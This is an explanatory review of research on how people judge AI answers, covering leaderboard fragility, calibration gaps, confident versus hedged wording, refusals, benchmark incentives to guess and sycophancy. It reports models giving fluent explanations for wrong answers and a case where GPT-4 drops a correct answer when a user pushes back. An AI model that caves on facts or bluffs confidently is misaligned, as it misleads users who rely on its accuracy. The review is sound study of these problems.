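Individual mistakes should average out over millions of votes. Huang and colleagues tested this by looking for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ranking exactly.

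In an older set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing just two moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th.

Upsets have this much influence because, under the Bradley-Terry model, a loss lowers a model's score in proportion to the chance it had of winning. Losing a matchup it had a 95% chance of winning lowers the score almost twice as much as losing one it had a 50% chance of winning. A mistaken vote for a weak opponent therefore does more damage than a loss to a strong one. In MIT's *Study* (2026), a news article about the research, senior author Tamara Broderick suggests that such voters may have clicked the wrong answer, not paid attention, or not known which was better.

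Other rankings were less fragile, though most were still sensitive:

| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change first place | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
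| MT-bench, human experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

These are worst cases. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly change nothing, and the two leading models were versions of the same product with nearly equal scores. Close contests are easy to tip however carefully people judge them. Basketball results, which don't depend on voters, are about as fragile as the AI judge's. Arena publishes margins of error that help readers spot such near-ties, but Huang and colleagues found cases where a model led alone even after allowing for those margins, then lost that status when they removed a few votes.

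MT-bench, a set of 80 questions written to tell models apart, was by far the most stable. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its expert judges and careful questions. But it also compared only six models, and leaders are likely to be further apart in a small field.

The study is a good reason to ignore small differences at the top of a leaderboard. It is less relevant to the influence of cues such as confidence and style, because removing a few votes does not remove a preference that most voters share.

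### Differences between languages and topics

An overall score also hides differences between groups of votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* divided about 89,000 decisive votes by language and by task. The five leading models moved by an average of 5 to 14 places when the ranking used votes from a single language family. Grok 4, one of those five, ranked last of 52 models on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

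Chance probably accounts for some of this, because the study ranked 52 models in groups with as few as 50 votes and tested each group's ranking on the same votes that produced it. Even real differences between languages need not mean that people's tastes conflict, since a model that writes poor Arabic ought to lose votes in Arabic.

The paper also reports that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because for each of them another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models. An average split of 64 to 36 would produce the same figure, so it need not mean that voters disagree deeply. Close splits are to be expected because the site shows high-scoring models more often, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), and these models are close in strength. In early May 2026, only 50 points separated the first model from the fiftieth. The paper gives the first model a 53% chance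 of beating the fiftieth, but on Arena's scale a 50-point lead means about 57%.

Tasks made less difference than languages in that analysis, which used Arena's ten broad task labels. Li and colleagues also found in 2024 that rankings were fairly similar across tasks. Jung and colleagues found larger differences when they used 53 narrower topics. The rank correlation with the overall leaderboard was above 0.93 for home maintenance, but 0.76 for quick factual questions and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing.

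Jung and colleagues asked a language model to explain those wins, and it consistently cited correctness and precision. An AI's guess about voters' reasons is weak evidence. If the guess is right, though, voters did reward accuracy on these prompts, but this barely affected the overall ranking because such prompts are rare.

### The French government's arena

The French government has run compar:IA, a site that collects votes and ranks models in the same way as Arena, since October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that by February 2026 the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with 89% of the data in French.

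The questions are different, however. Science and technology account for 18% of topic labels and education for 14%, probably because many schools and universities use the site. A national digital-skills programme has added the site to its AI course, and the operators expect more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. A ranking based on these votes would differ from Arena's even if both groups of voters judged answers the same way.

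Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about their voters. The site requires no account and collects no data on age, profession or education, so they cannot reweight the votes to match the French population. They believe that their visitors are more interested in AI than most people, and that many type short test questions instead of real tasks. Since the site may publish any prompt, people tend to avoid using it for confidential work, so it has few prompts about law and healthcare. They add that some voters may not read both answers, and may favour the longer or more confident one when the two are similar in quality.

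For these reasons they call their ranking "indicative rather than definitive" and say it should not serve as a formal benchmark. They are considering separate arenas for professional fields, with selected, consenting participants. There, researchers could at least find out whether the people judging a legal or medical answer knew the subject.

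## Confidence and fluency as signs of accuracy

A vote does not show whether the voter believed the answer, but several experiments have asked people directly how likely an AI answer is to be correct, or told them to look for errors. Participants accepted many wrong answers, and they usually found an answer more believable when it was worded confidently or had a longer explanation. Most of the studies used models from 2022 to 2024, which made more mistakes than current ones, so their error rates are out of date. Their findings about readers may be less outdated, though people have since had years of practice with chatbots.

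### Stated confidence, assertive wording and fluent prose

Studies often mix several features that make an answer sound right. *Stated confidence* is an explicit claim about how sure the speaker is, such as "I'm sure" or "90% certain". *Assertive wording* presents a claim as plain fact, without stating how sure the speaker is. *Fluent prose* is clear, grammatical and well organised, and it can express doubt as easily as certainty. In the Moon example, both answers were fluent. The long wrong answer was also assertive but stated no level of confidence, while the short right answer was hedged.

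Asking a model to sound more confident usually changes several of these features at once, and often the content too, so it is hard to tell which change persuaded the reader.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge from an explanation whether a model's answer is right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 336 trivia questions. The procedure had three steps:

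1. The researchers read the model's confidence from the probabilities it computes for possible next words. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other three. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false, and took the probability of "true".
2. They gave the model its own answer and asked it to write an explanation.
3. They showed participants the question and the explanation, but not the model's confidence, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

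In the first experiment, 122 people each rated 40 answers. Steyvers and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's confidence on two measures. The first, calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, confₘ is people's average confidence in the group's answers, and accₘ is the share of those answers that are correct. If people's confidence in a group of answers averages 90% but only 60% are right, that group's error is 0.30. The second measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

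The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's own, and the *discrimination gap* is the corresponding difference in discrimination.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, people reading default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, people reading matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
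| Discrimination, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination, people reading default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination, people reading matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

People reading the default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well, so they contained information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

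The calibration gap varies more between models. It was about 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM2, but only 0.02 for GPT-4o-mini. The choice of questions may also have exaggerated people's overconfidence in the models. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, and GPT-4o-mini got 63% of them right, compared with 85% in a larger sample of the same trivia. A participant who expected the model's usual accuracy would have overrated it for that reason alone. This can't explain the result for PaLM2, which was about as accurate in the experiment as on the full test. Its readers had the largest calibration error.

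### The effect of length and stated confidence on belief

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models word each answer in nine ways, combining three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with three lengths of explanation (long, short or none). Answers with no explanation had only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Another 179 people rated the answers, each seeing only one version of any question.

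People believed the answer more when the model expressed more confidence, and also when the explanation was longer. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times more probable if length affected belief than if it did not. But longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the analysis favoured no real difference.

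This result shows that these cues affect how accurate people think an answer is. The design is much stronger than the regressions on Arena votes because the model's chosen answer stayed the same while the length and stated confidence of the response varied. However, the explanations also differed in content. A model asked why it was not sure would give reasons for doubt, and one short "not sure" explanation ended by endorsing a different option. The versions without an explanation are a cleaner test because only the level of certainty changes.

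The participants who showed this extra belief could also rarely check the answer. On the multiple-choice questions, they read the model's answer before giving their own, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were not significantly better at judging the model than those who rated it lower.

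### When confidence is a good sign

Trusting a confident speaker is sensible if the speaker tends to sound confident when right and hesitant when wrong. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment:

odds of being right, given a confident answer = odds beforehand × P(confident if right) / P(confident if wrong)

Suppose a colleague is right 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. She sounds sure in 80% of the cases where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong. Her sounding sure multiplies the odds by four, to 6 to 1, so a confident answer from her is right about 86% of the time. Now suppose a chatbot is also right 60% of the time but always sounds sure. The ratio is one, and its confidence carries no information. A listener who applies the habit learned from the colleague will give the chatbot 86% and be 26 points too high. (These numbers are invented.)

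Among people, confidence and fluency are usually signs of accuracy, because colleagues remember who was sure and wrong, and explaining a technical subject fluently normally takes some knowledge of it. A language model can produce a fluent explanation whether or not its answer is right. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, models produced explanations for wrong answers as readily as for right ones, and the explanations expressed certainty about any answer when the prompt called for it.

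An explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it makes sense to people) from its faithfulness to the model's actual process. Sun warns that a readable and persuasive explanation can be unfaithful, and can then give users unjustified confidence.

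If people misjudge answers because the wording carries no information, they should judge better when it does. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" up to a confidence of 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. Both gaps shrank for all three models, as the rows for matched wording show. The researchers chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger than it should. But even averaged over every cut-off they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 and calibration error was 0.203, both better than with default explanations.

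People became better at judging the model's answers, but their own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better one to offer. A voter comparing two models can act on such doubt more easily, because a second answer is already on the screen.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

An assertive tone can also make people miss errors, even when their task is to find them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate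 the true error rates.

| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Ranking the tones for accuracy by the crowdworkers' reports would have put them in exactly the wrong order. The crowdworkers reported errors at a little over half the researchers' rate in cautious answers and at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones.

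The sample is small. The 300 answers covered five kinds of instruction, so there were at most about 60 for each tone, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is roughly eight answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could recognise the tone as they read. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which would explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers thought they contained more.

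This may be partly because people's general impression of an answer affects how they judge its details. When Hosking and colleagues paired an answer with the wrong prompt, raters marked more factual errors in it, although the mismatch did not make its facts any less true. A hesitant answer may likewise seem weak overall and therefore more likely to be wrong.

Difficult language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple words and 4.4% of those full of technical terms, a difference that was not significant. The researchers found errors in 25.0% and 18.6% respectively, so the technical answers did seem to be a little more accurate.

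### Programmers and wrong ChatGPT answers

Programmers can test an answer by running the code, but they still miss errors. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They found at least one error in 52% of the answers. The code rarely had syntax errors. Most coding errors came from faulty logic or from functions that did not exist or did something else, which are harder to spot by reading.

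They then asked 12 programmers, mostly students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones from the site. The researchers drew eight of the 517 questions at random, and ChatGPT had been wrong on five of them. Participants had 20 minutes and could run code and search the web, except for Stack Overflow and ChatGPT. Participants failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. When asked why, seven of the 12 mentioned ChatGPT's thorough, readable and apparently insightful explanations, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. The ratings showed no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing the errors, but the group could easily have been too small to reveal one.

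The 12 programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human-written one in 35% of 56 comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The 77% figure is high partly because ChatGPT was wrong on most of the questions. Participants preferred the human answers overall and rated them as more correct, at 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2 for ChatGPT's. Still, they preferred a wrong ChatGPT answer in roughly 15 comparisons. If the human answers in those comparisons were correct, participants chose wrong answers over correct ones, even though ten of the 12 named correctness as a main reason for their choices.

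The study cannot show that fluency caused the participants' mistakes, because ChatGPT's answers also differed from the human ones in tone, length, structure and content. The participants' own explanations of their mistakes are only weak evidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims with help from an AI explanation, retrieved passages or both. Hosking and colleagues summarise its finding as people relying too much on convincing but incorrect explanations. People's average confidence in their wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, though it was lower with AI explanations alone than with the retrieved passages.

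### Willingness to say "I don't know"

Access to AI advice can also change whether people answer a question at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some participants could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice would not improve people's answers.

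In three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer:

| Experiment | No AI | AI available | No AI, accuracy paid | AI available, accuracy paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
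| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When people were not paid for accuracy, those with access to AI answered 9% of questions correctly, while those without AI answered 28% correctly. Some people with AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Their confidence averaged 76 on a 100-point scale, compared with 30 for people without AI.

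Payment made people somewhat more careful. In the third experiment, which reminded them of the stakes before every question, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They still got about three-quarters of the questions wrong. On these figures, the average participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over six questions under the payment rule, and the average participant without it about 3 cents.

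Under that rule, an answer is worth giving whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. In the second experiment, people with access to AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 74, though only 17% of their answers were right. If they meant 74 as a probability, answering was reasonable given what they believed. Their mistake was believing the AI's advice, and a small reward for accuracy did little to correct it.

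People used to leading models had grounds to expect good advice, because GPT-5.5 and other such models often got most of the same questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough, but they did not test this by comparing a fluent answer with a clumsy one, or an AI with another source such as a reference book or a friend. People might stop saying "I don't know" whenever they are offered any answer, fluent or not. We also don't know how large the effect is when the advice is usually right, as it would be with most everyday questions.

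The paper describes similar results from earlier experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied the accuracy of an AI's advice. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure removed the effect.

### Confident accusations that people rejected

Confidence does not always persuade. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to decide whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were true or contained lies. Each account came with a verdict from an invented AI lie detector, shown on a slider from "deceptive" to "truthful", with more confident verdicts further from the middle. Participants were told that the detector was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and gave their own verdict on the same kind of slider.

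People moved the verdict an average of 19 points towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale when the detector classified an account as deceptive, but only 5 points towards "deceptive" when it classified an account as truthful. They changed confident verdicts more than less confident ones, especially when the verdict was "deceptive".

Some of that pattern would appear even if participants ignored the detector. A participant who always left the slider in the middle would be 45 points away from a very confident verdict and 5 points away from an indecisive one, whether the verdict was an accusation or a finding of honesty. But when Loconte and colleagues measured how far participants departed from the detector's verdict, regardless of direction, the distance grew with the detector's confidence for accusations and stayed about the same for verdicts of honesty. Participants therefore do seem to resist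 confident accusations.

This resistance made people less accurate when the detector was good. The accurate detector scored 0.90 on the same measure of discrimination that Steyvers and colleagues used, while the people it advised scored 0.76. With the poor detector, people did no better than the detector alone. The study also found that the combined effect of confidence and type of verdict depended on the detector's accuracy, but this result disappeared when the researchers added back 120 people they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.

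Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to call someone a liar. Many participants also thought they were better at spotting lies than the detector, and their judgments differed more from its verdicts than other participants' did. Few people are that confident in their memory of a small detail in an animated film, such as a turtle's colour, which may be why participants in the film experiments deferred to AI so readily. The lie detector gave no reasons for its verdicts, so the study does not show whether a fluent written argument that the speaker was lying would have persuaded more people.

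## Do hedged answers and refusals lose approval?

When a chatbot is likely to be wrong, it can hedge its answer or refuse to give one. Either response may keep the user from acting on a mistake, but it may also lose the chatbot a vote or a thumbs-up. Experiments show fairly clearly that people rely less on hedged answers, but there is less evidence about approval. People rate refusals very low. In rating data, hedged answers score only slightly lower than unhedged ones, and this may be partly because some of them are wrong.

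### Four ways to express doubt

Suppose a user asks when a local bridge opened. The chatbot, or the company that runs it, could express doubt in at least four ways:

| Form | Example | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge that follows real uncertainty | "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1932", only where the model is likely to be wrong | This answer is less reliable than most |
| Blanket disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes", under every answer | Nothing about this answer in particular |
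| Numerical confidence | "1932 (70% confident)" | How likely the answer is to be right, if the number is well calibrated |
| Refusal | "I'm unable to answer that question" | Only that they must look elsewhere |

A finding about one of these may not hold for another. A hedge's wording alone also doesn't show which kind it is. If an experimenter adds "I'm not sure" at random, it gives the reader no more information about a particular answer than a disclaimer would. None of the experiments described below tested blanket disclaimers.

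Research on numerical confidence mostly concerns people's decisions. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) concludes from earlier work that numbers are precise, but that people, even experts, often misread them and tend to prefer words. It cites one experiment in which seeing an AI's numerical confidence improved people's performance. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites another in which people accepted high-confidence advice more often but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

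### Random hedges on medical answers

Kim and colleagues gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge instead of a plain "yes" or "no", either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of the answer stayed the same.

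| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

On all four measures, the group with first-person hedges differed significantly from the group without hedges. The group with impersonal hedges did not differ significantly on any of them. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues traced the gain in accuracy to people agreeing less often with the AI's wrong answers, although they still agreed with some. (Poelitz and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that hedges did not improve accuracy, but the first-person hedges did.)

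Random hedges helped here partly because the AI was wrong half the time, so making people doubt it and search the web was likely to help. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same hedges might have led people to reject correct answers. The hedges also seem to have made people warier of the system as a whole, because participants in the first-person group were about as accurate when an answer had no hedge (73.6%) as when it had one (75.7%).

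Participants' wish to use the system, the measure closest to approval, fell by a third of a point with first-person hedges, and one participant complained that the system was too "non-committal" to trust. People made fewer mistakes with the hedged version, but a developer who asked users which version they would like to keep would probably have chosen the unhedged one. The drop may depend on how often the hedges appeared, since the system hedged half of its answers and few products would do so. It also depended on the wording, because impersonal hedges did not cause it.

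### When hedges mark the wrong answers

Hedges are far more useful when they reliably mark errors. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. An AI proposed an answer, and participants chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up.

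Twenty-five people first saw only the opening words of Marvin's answers. They relied on openings such as "I'm certain it's" about 90% of the time, and on hedged openings only about 10% of the time. They relied on plain statements such as "The answer is" about as often as on claims of certainty.

New groups of 25 then played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. When Marvin sounded confident on every right answer and hedged on every wrong one, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group got five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They scored 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the last 30, when Marvin's wording was reliable again. A third group got five hedged right answers instead, and scored 66% early on but 98% afterwards. Needless hedges lowered scores more at first, but participants recovered from them completely. The groups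 were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to filter out careless ones.

Marvin's wording was reliable because the researchers knew the answers. A deployed model has to decide for itself when to hedge. Poelitz and colleagues compared these two situations using recordings of a puzzle task, in which a person who can see a target pattern tells an AI which piece to place. The AI can see the pieces but not the pattern. In the study, 210 people in the United Kingdom took the human partner's side, and said whether they would accept each of the AI's placements or intervene. The AI had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time. The table shows what participants in each group saw and how often they accepted the placements:

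| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Message, description and hedges that the researchers put on wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| Message, description and hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

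The original messages gave people no way to tell right placements from wrong ones. Describing the piece helped, and adding accurate hedges helped further. The researchers hedged about half of the wrong placements, and participants accepted those 34% of the time, compared with 59% when they saw the same placements described without a hedge. Participants accepted right placements 74% of the time instead of 79%, a difference that could easily be chance. Hedging some wrong answers therefore did little harm to the acceptance of right ones, but no right placement in this group had a hedge, so the effect of hedging a right answer is unknown from this result.

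For the group with the AI's own hedges, Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model in the recordings, to estimate the probability that each piece was the intended one. They added a hedge when the probabilities were widely spread. These estimates were no better than chance at separating right placements from wrong ones. Of the 42 hedges, 29 (69%) fell on wrong placements, but about 64% of all placements were wrong.

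Participants accepted right placements with a mistaken hedge 49% of the time, compared with 87% when they saw the same placements without a hedge. There were only 13 such placements, and Poelitz and colleagues did not test the difference for significance. Acceptance of the wrong placements that the AI hedged fell from 57% to 41%, which could be due to chance. Overall, people who saw the AI's own hedges were significantly worse at telling right placements from wrong ones than people who saw the researchers' hedges, and no better than people who saw descriptions alone.

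Better uncertainty estimates might improve the result, as matching the wording to the model's confidence did in the calibration-gap experiments. In the puzzle task, the estimates were weak even for newer models. Across a larger set of placements, their scores for discriminating correct from incorrect placements ranged from 0.55 to 0.66 (0.5 is chance) for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### Hedges in preference data

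Someone may approve of a hedged answer without acting on it, because they appreciate the warning. To check whether raters penalize hedging, Zhou and colleagues examined four collections of paired texts that developers had used to train a reward model, including data from OpenAI and Anthropic. They compared how often set phrases expressing doubt or certainty appeared in the texts that raters chose and in those they rejected.

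Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, so a text with a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time. On the Arena scale, that is a disadvantage of about 20 points, roughly half the advantage a text gains from one standard deviation of extra length in Arena votes. The gap was somewhat larger in direct comparisons, where raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than unhedged ones.

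Raters did not favour explicit certainty either. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and plain statements did best. This matches the trivia game, where people relied on plain statements as much as on emphatic ones. Training a model on these choices would tend to discourage hedges without encouraging claims of certainty, and the reward model that Zhou and colleagues examined did score hedged openings lowest.

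Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a human bias against uncertainty, but they do not report controlling for correctness. When they asked nine models from 2023 to answer multiple-choice questions and state how sure they were, answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. If hedged texts in the preference data were also wrong more often, raters who cared only about accuracy would have chosen them less often too. Searching for set phrases also cannot distinguish a hedge about a fact from a "maybe" in a friendly suggestion. Hedged texts in the data lost slightly more often than they won, but some or all of that gap may reflect their content rather than the hedging.

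### Ratings of refusals

The evidence about refusals is clearer, because one experiment measured satisfaction directly. In February 2026, Nahar, Lee and colleagues, in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Some replies were correct, some hallucinations (plausible but false answers, which the researchers had requested) and some refusals. One group saw no refusals, while the others saw either two or four. Half of the groups with refusals also saw a reason for them, either that the AI had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

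| Reply | Satisfaction (1–5) | Perceived accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.7–3.8 | 3.9–4.0 |
| Hallucination | 3.0–3.1 | 3.1–3.2 |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 | not asked |
| Refusal with a reason, two in 18 | 1.9 | not asked |
| Refusal with a reason, four in 18 | 1.4 | not asked |

People were much less satisfied with a refusal than with a false answer. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with occasional refusals by 0.7 points, but the rise was not significant when refusals were frequent. Even the highest-rated refusals scored more than a point below false answers.

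Participants rated hallucinations as less accurate than correct answers on average, so Nahar and colleagues argue that satisfaction must depend on more than perceived accuracy. This does not mean that people knowingly preferred false answers. Hallucinations scored slightly above the middle of the accuracy scale, which suggests that many participants thought these answers might be right. Nobody told participants during the task which answers were false, and they lost nothing by believing one. A good chatbot could also have answered the questions, so a refusal may have looked like incompetence. People might be more forgiving of a refusal if the question had no known answer.

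This experiment found no sign that refusing some questions made a system's other answers more believable. Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers about the same whether or not the system sometimes refused, and the same was true for hallucinations.

Average ratings of the whole system, however, did not differ significantly between groups. Participants gave these ratings after all 18 replies, judging qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and whether they intended to use the system again. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty clearly preferred the system that never refused, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. A developer who collects a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on every reply would therefore see a heavy penalty for refusals, but might see none in a survey at the end of a session. Participants saw at most four refusals in about 17 minutes, so the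 study cannot show whether people would eventually abandon a system that refused often.

### Why benchmarks can reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that many benchmarks (standard tests with known answers) encourage models to guess because they give no credit for "I don't know". If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it, however unlikely it is to be right. Developers who select models by their scores will therefore favour those that guess.

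Penalizing errors changes the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when p is above 50%, the same threshold as in the film-question experiments.

This argument is about how developers grade tests, so it is not evidence about what users approve of. The refusal experiment suggests, however, that satisfaction ratings could encourage guessing more strongly than these benchmarks do. The benchmarks give a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know", so a model gains nothing by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. In the experiment, a false answer scored about 3.0 and an unexplained refusal 1.2, so a model optimised for immediate satisfaction would gain by answering even when it was sure to be wrong. That incentive would weaken if users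 discovered the errors before rating the answers.

### A hedged right answer against a confident wrong one

None of these user studies measures how often people would vote for a hedged right answer over a confident wrong one. The experiments on medical questions, trivia, puzzles and refusals showed people one reply at a time. The preference data contain pairs, but Zhou and colleagues did not separate out the pairs in which the hedged text was right and the other was wrong.

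The puzzle experiment comes closest to showing that misplaced hedges can lead people to accept wrong answers more often than right ones. Participants who saw the AI's own hedges accepted 49% of the right placements that carried a hedge and 62% of the wrong placements that did not. Another group saw the same placements without hedges and accepted 87% of the right ones and 56% of the wrong ones. But participants judged each placement separately, and the comparison includes only 13 right ones.

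A vote between two answers could turn out differently. If the answers contradict each other, the voter knows that at least one is wrong and may check. If voters do not check, and the penalty for hedging is as small as in the preference data, the hedged right answer would still win about 47% of the votes. It could do far worse if people voted as they played the trivia game, where they relied on about 90% of the plain openings and 10% of the hedged ones. In that game, though, they had only the opening words to judge by and could look the answer up instead.

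## Agreement and flattery

Users may also approve of an answer because it agrees with them or makes them feel good about themselves. In several experiments, people gave higher ratings to an AI that took their side than to one that told them they were wrong. It is less clear that people prefer flattery to an ordinary polite answer. On factual questions, most raters choose a well-explained correction over a well-written falsehood, though less reliably when the question is hard.

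### Three forms of sycophancy

Researchers use the word sycophancy for several kinds of behaviour. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring it in the literature and criticises the lack of research on how people perceive it. Three kinds matter most here, and only one involves a clear right answer.

*Giving way on a fact* is the simplest kind of sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and the model correctly names China. When the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the model apologises and names India. Anyone can check this error against the production figures.

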